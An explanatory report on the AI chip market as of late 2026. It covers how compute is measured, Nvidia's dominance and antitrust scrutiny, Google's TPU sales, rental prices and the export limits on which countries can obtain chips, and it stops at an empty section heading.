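# Who Sells AI Chips and Which Countries Can Buy Them

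## AI chips, how they are counted, and what can stop a country getting them

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built to do in parallel the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI requires. The best known are the graphics processors (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres. Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD (Instinct) and, in China, Huawei (Ascend) also design AI chips.

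Few companies design AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the advanced ones, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The US government has restricted sales to China since October 2022, and a 2025 plan, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have capped sales to most other countries too. How much compute (computing capacity for AI, owned or rented) a country can get therefore depends on foreign companies and governments as well as its own budget and power grid.

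### Training a model and running it

To train a model, a developer feeds it a large amount of text or other data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time to reduce its errors. Each adjustment builds on the one before, so thousands of chips have to work on the same step and exchange results before any of them can start the next. This requires a great deal of arithmetic and very fast links between chips, usually at one site and for weeks. OpenAI's GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that the same run would take under two hours on Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis.

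Running a finished model is called inference, and it makes different demands on the hardware than training does. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt in parallel, at a speed limited by its arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its speed is usually limited by how fast it can read its memory. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to *Chip Specifications*, data pages from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The chip has to read all of it for every token, which takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99%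 of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that each read of the model produces a token for every user, but each conversation in progress takes up additional memory.

Training a leading model takes one very large cluster or a few closely linked ones. The record size for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. A country that only wants to run models can spread the work over many smaller sites, but running a large model still takes a minimum amount of hardware. Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory at 16-bit precision, more than the 640 gigabytes in a standard server of eight H100s, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* by the venture investor Wing VC.

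### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The H100-equivalent expresses compute as the number of H100s with the same total peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, compares chips by their speed on dense operations, so it ignores the speed-up some chips get from skipping zeros. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

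US export rules use another measure, total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. At 16 bits it does 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives almost exactly the same number. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so without the multiplication a seller could change a chip's rating by quoting a different format. A ceiling of 100 million TPP, for example, would be about 6,300 H100s.

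The ratios in the table are derived from Epoch AI's sales data and chip specifications, and each TPP figure is a ratio multiplied by the H100's TPP. The Huawei figure is the least certain.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (a slowed-down version for China) | 0.15 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.32 | 5,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 12,200 |
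| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 15,800 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 | 20,900 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 36,000 |

Both units measure only peak arithmetic speed, so they miss gains from better memory. The H200 gets the same score as the H100 in both units because its arithmetic speed is the same, but it has more and faster memory (141 gigabytes, read at 4.8 trillion bytes a second). According to Wing VC, it delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's output on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

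Networking can matter as much. SemiAnalysis compared two Nvidia racks of 72 chips each, running a large Chinese model, in *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. Based on its specifications, the newer rack should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar as the older one. In the tests it did up to 2.31 times as much, because its extra memory let engineers spread the model across the linked chips in a way that did not fit on the older rack. The remaining factor is software, since a chip gets near its peak only if the code keeps its arithmetic units busy, and that takes years of work on programming tools.

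H100-equivalents are a fair guide to training capacity but a rougher guide to inference capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

### How much compute there is

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as they had a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

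These figures are estimates because most companies do not publish how many AI chips they sell. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue and average prices. In most of Epoch AI's estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The total omits some smaller designers and includes chips that owners have retired, but neither should change it much.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, dated 29 October 2026, is that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Its older figure, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, is for the total stock rather than quarterly sales and includes the 2023 surge.

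As a rough estimate, the total sold by the end of 2026 would be a little over 50 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, which means about 13 million were added that year, and that two and a half times as many are added in 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to double or triple over the year, which would put it at 40 to 60 million.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, using customs data, that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so.

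### Buying chips, renting them, or paying for answers

Buying chips gives the most control, because the owner decides which models to train or run, keeps its data on its own machines and can rent out spare computing time. But the owner has to pay up front. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed that the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, which Epoch AI calculates is an average of $25,000 each. Most buyers of the next generation buy it in racks of 72 chips, and analysts' estimates for an early version range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million a rack. The owner also has to pay for storage, cooling, power equipment, a building and land.

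A foreign government cannot easily take back chips that are already installed. It can block further shipments, and the seller can withhold repairs and software updates, so a cut-off takes effect slowly as the hardware ages. In a March 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

Renting, or remote access, means paying for time on chips in somebody else's data centre, which the tenant can use to train its own model. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. One provider, GMI Cloud, lists the H100 at $2.00 an hour. At that rate, a tenant would have to rent one constantly for about 17 months to spend as much as the bare chip costs.

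Renting is risky because the provider can end the contract, or its government can order it to, and the tenant then loses everything at once with nothing to resell. That government is usually American. Epoch AI estimates that the five US hyperscalers, the giant data centre operators Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The law has been looser on renting than on buying. According to Epoch AI, before the US issued a new rule in November 2026, its controls generally permitted Chinese customers to use chips outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

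A user can also pay for a finished model's answers, by subscription or by the amount of text, instead of obtaining hardware. This requires no capital and little expertise. But the developer decides what the model will refuse to do, when to withdraw it and which countries to serve, and the developer, its cloud host or a government with power over either can close the account. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, reduce this dependence. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that they trailed the best closed models by about four months. A country can keep running a downloaded copy whatever the developer later decides, but it still needs some chips of its own to do so.

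### Permission, supply, money and power

Four limits can restrict how much compute a country has. The binding limit is the one whose removal alone would let the country have more. "Can buy as much as it wants" means something different for each limit.

Export law can limit a country's access to AI chips. An export licence is a government's consent to a particular sale abroad, and the most important licensing office for AI chips is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. When a sale needs a licence, a buyer with cash, a site and a willing seller can still legally buy only the quantity the licence allows. China faces the tightest limits.

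Supply is the limit when the sale is legal and the buyer can pay, but factories cannot make enough chips. Leaders of most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in the year. A country in this position can order as many chips as it wants but will have to wait for them, probably behind American companies that placed larger orders earlier.

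Money is the hardest limit to see from outside, because in trade figures a lack of it looks the same as a lack of interest. A poor country may buy almost no chips even if nobody would turn down its order. Buying 10,000 H100s would cost about $250 million before servers or a building, a serious sum for its treasury, and would have added 0.05% to the world's stock at the end of 2025. Worldwide capital spending on AI, by comparison, was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five US hyperscalers were on track to spend more on investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

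The last limit is the power, sites and skilled staff needed to run the chips, without which a country can buy them but not use them. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a whole data centre draws about twice as much as its chips, so 100,000 chips need about 200 megawatts. They also need a grid connection, cooling, and engineers who can keep a large cluster running when parts of it fail, which happens regularly.

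Renting chips abroad changes which limits a country faces. The country pays by the hour instead of buying the chips, and the host country supplies the electricity and engineers, but the computing falls under the host country's law. If a country insists on having the chips at home, removing one limit may still leave it held back by another. For example, a country with a licence for 100,000 chips but 50 megawatts of spare power can run only about 25,000 of them.

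## Nvidia: the seller of most AI chips

Whether a country buys AI chips or rents them, they will probably be Nvidia's. The company began by making graphics cards for video games and now earns 93% of its revenue from data centres. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, and kept roughly 75 cents of each dollar after the cost of producing what it sold. Jensen Huang, its co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is filling in. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress then raised the forecast for revenue growth in the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%.

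### Nvidia's share of AI compute

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia chips made up 65% of all AI compute sold up to the end of 2025, down from 100% in early 2022. The 100% mostly reflects missing data on rivals. Epoch AI tracks five vendors (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei), and its figures for Google's TPUs start only in 2023, although Google had been using them for years by then. Nvidia's share has therefore fallen less than these figures suggest. The 65% is probably a little high too, because the count omits smaller designers and the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. If those made up 5% of all compute, Nvidia's share would be about 62%.

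Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its ownership estimates because the data were not final, so revenue is the best guide to what has happened since. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October 2026, while the compute that all vendors sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Nvidia would have kept its share of that compute if it sold about a fifth more compute per dollar of revenue than a year before. A new generation of chips could easily provide that increase, but higher memory prices reduce the compute sold per dollar, so Nvidia's share could have risen or fallen.

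Antitrust authorities measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. The table applies this measure to Epoch AI's estimates of shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025, as the chart site Voronoi published them.

| Vendor | H100-equivalents shipped | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
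| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6% | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100% | 4,823 |

US merger guidelines consider a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The index for AI chips is about 4,800, nearly as high as for a market split evenly between two companies. Nvidia's share alone is enough to put the index above 1,800, and would be until it fell to 42%. Assuming untracked vendors hold 5% of the market lowers the index only to about 4,400.

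Nvidia's share for the quarter is also almost the same as its cumulative share. A cumulative share falls only when the newest quarter's share is lower, so Nvidia's was no longer falling by the end of 2025.

A foreign buyer has fewer sellers to choose from than the table lists. Google and Amazon designed their chips for their own data centres, and in 2025 outsiders could generally rent time on them but not buy them. That leaves Nvidia, AMD and Huawei as sellers of merchant chips, which outside buyers can own. The three companies shipped 3.32 million H100-equivalents in the quarter. Nvidia's share was 89%, and the concentration index for this smaller market is about 8,000. Google began selling TPU systems to outside customers in 2026, which should lower Nvidia's share and the index somewhat.

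If a government ordered 100,000 H100-equivalents for delivery in a single quarter, the order would equal 3% of Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 and 44% of AMD's. AMD could not fill the order without making many of its other customers wait, and as an American company it needs the same export licences as Nvidia. A government that rents chips has more options than one that buys them, because it can also rent Google's or Amazon's.

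### What keeps buyers with Nvidia

Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, in 2007. Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch. For each operation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, the framework runs a kernel, a short program tuned for a particular chip. Nvidia and its users have spent almost twenty years writing and correcting kernels for its hardware, along with the libraries that move data between chips. AMD, Huawei and Amazon have their own equivalents of CUDA, and a common model may run on their chips with few changes. But a developer whose model depends on custom kernels has to rewrite and retune them, and track down faults that may appear only when thousands of chips run together.

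Moving a model to different chips can also change what it writes. Chips round the result of every addition, so (A + B) + C can differ slightly from A + (B + C), and different chips add in different orders. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which accuracy varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, partly because of the hardware. A hospital that had tested a model on Nvidia chips would need to test it again after a move.

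Ríos and colleagues also examined which hardware developers use by searching the documentation of the roughly 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of May 2026. They found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any hardware for more than 40%, so at least 68% of the models with some evidence used Nvidia. Chinese developers increasingly used domestic chips as well, notably Huawei's. The count gives small and large models the same weight. It also treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of training on Nvidia chips, so it may include some models whose documentation only explains how to run them.

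Nvidia's lead is even larger in research papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects, based on counts up to 1 June, that Nvidia will account for 91% of mentions of AI chips in 2026 papers. Mentions of AMD nearly doubled, but only to 472, compared with 44,715 for Nvidia. However, papers are a poor guide to which chips the largest developers use, because those companies publish little about their hardware. OpenAI's disclosed contracts cover 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and 16 gigawatts of other chips, while Anthropic's cover 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems and 5 gigawatts of other chips. Much of this capacity was still unbuilt in July 2026, but the contracts show that the biggest customers are willing to do part of their work without CUDA.

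Buyer size probably explains the difference. Suppose that moving a company's software to another chip takes 50 engineers a year, at $500,000 each. That $25 million would add 10% to the price of 10,000 H100s, but only 0.1% to the price of a million. For a ministry or a university with a few thousand chips, a rival's hardware would have to be much cheaper to justify switching.

Nvidia's hardware also makes it harder for buyers to switch, because the company now sells complete racks. Nvidia's own links join the 72 GPUs in each rack, and other companies' GPUs do not fit. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that cloud operators now have to weigh networking, memory, rack power and cooling along with chip speed. An operator that has built its power supply and cooling around one design has a reason to order the same design again.

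Nvidia has also ordered components far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Its cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion, so at the same rate the commitments would last more than three years, though Nvidia will use them up sooner as it grows. Memory and advanced packaging are scarce, and a rival with a better chip would still have to secure enough of each to make it in large numbers.

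Even Nvidia cannot set the terms on which it buys memory. Fortune (2026) reported in August that server manufacturers had warned Microsoft, Google and Oracle of price increases as memory costs rose. Its headline put the increases at 15%. Nvidia is absorbing part of the cost and expects its gross margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027.

### Who gets the chips

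Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the October 2026 quarter, or 56% of the total. The other $47.5 billion came from a group that Nvidia labels "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise", which includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Sales to this group almost tripled in a year. Based on the growth rates, sales to hyperscalers rose by about 70% over the same period, and their share of the total fell from roughly 69% to 56%.

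Specialist clouds rent out much of what they buy, often to the same large companies, so sales to these clouds do not show that chips are spreading to a much wider set of users. For example, Air Street Press lists a commitment by the British cloud company Nscale to provide Microsoft with 200,000 chips. Nvidia counts such chips as sales to an AI cloud even though a hyperscaler will use them.

The five US hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents, but accounted for 56% of Nvidia's recent sales. One reason for the gap is that Google and Amazon also own large numbers of chips they designed themselves. Everyone else, including every government, every university and all of China, owned about 6 million H100-equivalents. Customers all over the world rent the hyperscalers' chips.

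When chips are scarce, a buyer needs a suitable site and enough power as well as the money. The first racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, went into operation at five cloud providers that had sites and power ready for a new type of rack: CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amsterdam-based Nebius. A government that wanted the newest chips in the autumn of 2026 would most likely have had to rent them.

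Nvidia also offers guarantees that let young cloud companies borrow money lenders would otherwise refuse them. This gives it some influence over which of its smaller customers can afford to order chips. Nvidia has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees for its cloud customers, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news summary. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts the company's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which implies about $150 billion to customers.

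Nvidia also sets conditions on how customers use its chips. In November 2026 it imposed on cloud partners abroad a 51% quota for non-Chinese use, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Its revenue forecast for the following quarter includes no sales of data centre processors to China.

Large national orders can take years to become working machines. On 1 July 2026, Air Street Press counted 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips (the generation before Vera Rubin) in operation, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million that companies or governments had only announced. The count includes only projects with public details, so it misses many chips in private data centres. It is more informative about national plans, such as South Korea's programme for 260,000 Blackwell chips, because governments like to publicise them.

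### Rental prices in 2026

Cloud companies can change their rental prices daily, so rents quickly show whether compute is scarce. Rents rose for most of 2026. In May, Kress said that they had gone up 20% that year for the H100 and 15% for the A100, a chip from 2020 (Duprey, 2026, *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*). Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, so the increase was a sign of a shortage.

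The rise was uneven. In the same month, H200 rents fell from $7 an hour to about $4 in three weeks on an index from the rental marketplace Ornn, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*. By July it was a seller's market again for all but the largest customers. SemiAnalysis knew of only a few specialist clouds that still offered one-year contracts, and some of them demanded full payment in advance. That prepayment could cover the cost of the whole cluster, so the customer in effect financed the cloud provider's purchase. A university or small government that pays its bills monthly would have struggled to compete.

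In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two prices for renting Nvidia's H100: $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals, and a median of $3.53 among advertised prices. The index gives more weight to large deals, while the median comes from 36 listings, so a small customer without a negotiated contract would probably pay closer to $3.53.

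By 22 November, H100 rents were nearly 60% higher than a year before, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. It reports that some analysts link the increase to tighter credit. Companies that cannot borrow to buy new chips may be renting old ones instead, which would push up rents even if demand for AI is no stronger.

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a Chinese account of that report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI and its data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. Musk confirmed the cut but said prices for the large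 clusters used in training were still rising.

Some companies renting compute had more than they needed. Anthropic handed back chips, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some start-ups were quietly looking for someone to take over their servers.

财联社 reports that compute became cheaper because a new US export control order left a temporary surplus of chips on the American market, while higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres reduced demand. The order restricts Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, and Parekh expects it to free up chips and data centre space in the United States. If so, a restriction on China has made compute cheaper for other countries, at least for a while.

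Hourly rents fell much less than long-contract prices. On Ornn's index, the on-demand price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. In early December it was $8.92 an hour, well above the $6.38 of three months earlier, and 中财网 reports that other indices were also broadly stable. At that price, a cloud company earns back what it paid for the chip in about nine months. The hourly price reflects how scarce chips are today, whereas the price of a three-to-five-year contract also depends on what both sides expect later. The steeper fall in long-contract prices suggests that cloud companies expect compute to get cheaper and want customers to commit now. The evidence for that fall comes from a handful of sellers over a few weeks, so it may be a brief dip.

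A country that was waiting for chips can get the lower prices only if it can commit to renting for several years, which takes either cash or good credit. A longer slump would help buyers too. Nvidia has to pay for the components it has ordered whether or not its usual customers want the chips, so it would have good reason to offer better terms to buyers who are now at the back of the queue. But the shortage may move from chips to the space and power needed to run them. SemiAnalysis considered data centre space the main constraint in 2025 and chip production the main one by early 2026. If chip supply now outgrows space and power, which it could, a country with spare electricity would be in a stronger position than one with spare cash.

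*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price users pay for a model's tokens plunged while GPU rents rose. It attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Over 2026 as a whole, it became cheaper for a country to use other people's models and more expensive to rent the hardware to run its own.

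### Antitrust inquiries

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since Joe Biden was president. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry covers the company's deals, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. For a country that depends on Nvidia, the question of pressure is the most important, because a customer that fears losing its place in the queue may not try AMD's chips even if they would suit it. Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*, reported on 29 October that the investigation was continuing. Nvidia also faces an antitrust investigation in France.

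A separate US inquiry concerns Groq, a start-up whose chips run finished models very quickly. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Companies must report large mergers to the authorities, who can try to block them, but licensing technology and hiring staff do not normally count as a merger. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to undo the deal.

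Nvidia replied that the Groq story is "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The company can also point out that Groq still exists and is free to license its technology to others. Stanciuc observes that this does not settle whether Groq can still compete as it did before. Air Street Press, which found that Groq's chip was the most cited start-up chip in 2026 papers, simply calls the deal an acquisition.

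The newest inquiry is into Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which the companies agreed to in September 2026. Officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control over a main channel for distributing AI models, and whether Nvidia could use the site to harm rivals. For instance, if Hugging Face made models easier to run on Nvidia chips than on others, that would add to the advantage Nvidia already has from CUDA. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and declined to comment on the inquiry.

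Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Semafor* that by 12 November the Justice Department had three proceedings open that could affect Nvidia, one of them on antitrust. Even if the department won a case, buyers would not get more chips quickly, because Nvidia's rivals rely on largely the same factories and memory makers. But buyers might find it easier to divide their orders between vendors. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, so that deal is the most likely to force an early decision.

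## Google, Amazon and AMD: the American alternatives

Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google designed it for its own data centres, later let cloud customers rent it, and in 2026 began selling complete TPU systems to other companies. Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chip businesses are much smaller. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are also designing chips.

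### How a TPU works and who helps to build it

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is multiplying grids of numbers. A GPU does this with thousands of small programmable cores, plus special units that multiply small blocks at a time. A TPU uses a few much larger grids of simple multipliers. One set of numbers stays in place while another flows through the grid. Each multiplier multiplies a pair of numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes the numbers on to its neighbours.

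The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, had a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers, so the chip could use a number 256 times after fetching it once. Fewer fetches save time and electricity. But calculations have to fit the grid, and one that is only 64 columns wide leaves three quarters of it idle. GPUs handle unusual calculations better, which is one reason researchers like them. The two designs have become more alike as GPUs have gained bigger multiplying units.

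Google sells TPUs as whole systems. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described a system as hardware, compilers, other software and optical networking assembled together (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Since April 2026, Google has had separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i), which succeed the TPUv7, or Ironwood.

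Broadcom, an American chip company, helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, and TSMC manufactures them. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPU chips in 2025. Google received TPUs equivalent to about 976,000 H100s in the fourth quarter alone and owned the equivalent of about 4 million by the end of the year, so it paid between $3,000 and $13,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's customers paid about $25,000 for a chip of the H100's generation. This comparison overstates Google's savings, because Google's figure leaves out much of the design work and Nvidia's newer chips give more compute per dollar than the H100. Still, it shows why a company that needs millions of chips would design its own.

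Broadcom is no longer Google's only design partner. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, reports that Google agreed in August to design chips for TPU systems with Marvell, another American company. The $12.2 billion is the value of shares covered by a warrant (a right to buy shares at a set price), not the size of a chip order. AMD, a rival in AI chips, supplies the ordinary processors that run alongside one of the newest TPUs, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

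Google, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest owner of AI compute, held about a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025. That was roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, about 4 million of them provided by TPUs. Google is still a big Nvidia customer, and Epoch AI estimates that it accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. Google's cloud customers want Nvidia chips, and one industry analyst cited by Epoch AI believes that Google could not get enough TPUs.

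### TPUs outside Google's cloud

Anthropic is the most important outside customer for Google's TPUs. In October 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors about a partnership with Anthropic covering a million TPUs, according to TheFly's *Alphabet says seeing AI deliver real results across the company*. If they were all TPUv7s, they would have the computing power of 2.3 million H100s, more than half that of all the TPUs in existence at the end of 2025.

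In April 2026, Alphabet announced on its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that "a select group of customers" would get TPUs in their own data centres. It named AI labs, financial trading firms and high-performance computing as sources of demand, and expected most of the revenue in 2027. The first systems arrived between April and June. Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026) notes that Alphabet's finance chief did not name the recipients or say whether any were governments. In September, *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*, from the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc, identified Anthropic as one buyer that would install TPUs in its own data centres.

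According to Kurian, Google had more than 100 "significant TPU customers" by October. They start out on Google's cloud, so most of them probably rent TPUs, and far fewer own them.

Google also supplies companies that rent TPUs to others. According to Campbell's *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing*, the investment firm Blackstone set up a venture with Google, now called Crux AI, and promised $5 billion towards 500 megawatts of TPUs. At about 2,000 watts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, that is about 250,000 chips. Crux aims to make them available in 2027.

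Meta was close to leasing 375 of the 500 megawatts of TPUs for five years, according to a Bloomberg report of 2 December relayed in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026). The terms could still change. If the deal goes through, 125 megawatts, or roughly 60,000 chips, will be left for everyone else. Crux has asked banks to increase its $22 billion loan to as much as $29 billion to buy more TPUs, according to *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026).

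Oracle will rent out Google's TPUs from 2027, the first time a rival hyperscaler has offered them, according to Hale's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (2026). The companies have not disclosed the number of chips, the models or the price, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Google has also approached smaller cloud companies backed by Nvidia, Chen reported in July in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* (2026).

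Morgan Stanley estimated in August 2026 that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of the year, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. The 2027 sales would amount to about 1.6 million chips worth $84 billion, or about a fifth of Nvidia's annualised data centre revenue in its October 2026 quarter. Sales on that scale would make Google a serious second seller, though mainly to very large customers.

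Google's own needs limit how much it can sell. In April, it told investors that its cloud revenue would have been higher if it could have met demand. In July, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the first priority was compute for developing Google's most advanced models. He said the company was still "supply constrained" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). TPU customers are therefore asking for chips that Google could use itself, often to train models that compete with theirs.

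It is unclear whether anyone outside the United States owns TPUs. Anthropic, Crux, Meta and Oracle are all American. Pichai named the South Korean internet company Kakao, Deutsche Börse of Germany and the Swiss drug maker Roche as customers for Google's AI infrastructure, but that infrastructure includes rented Nvidia chips as well as TPUs. The best hint of foreign ownership is a weak one from September, when the investor site Insider Monkey's *Google Is Taking Its AI Chips Outside the Cloud* described Google as testing whether its chips could become national infrastructure.

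Two obstacles for such buyers are getting smaller, and the first is software. Developers who wanted to run models on TPUs with the popular programs SGLang and vLLM used to need JAX, Google's own framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, new versions work directly with PyTorch, which Meta created and most developers use, and Meta already serves models on TPUs this way. A small team that runs standard open-weight models could now switch to TPUs with little rewriting, though a team with its own Nvidia kernels would still have to replace them.

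The other obstacle is that Google built its earlier TPUs for its own data centres. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports that Google added these two models in November, bringing the year's total to four new systems. According to LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026), the pair suit private data centres better than the cloud. The 8tx also supports confidential computing, which encrypts data so that the machine's operator cannot read it. That would let a foreign ministry rent chips with less fear of spying, though the operator could still switch them off.

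### Trainium, Instinct and chips from AI developers

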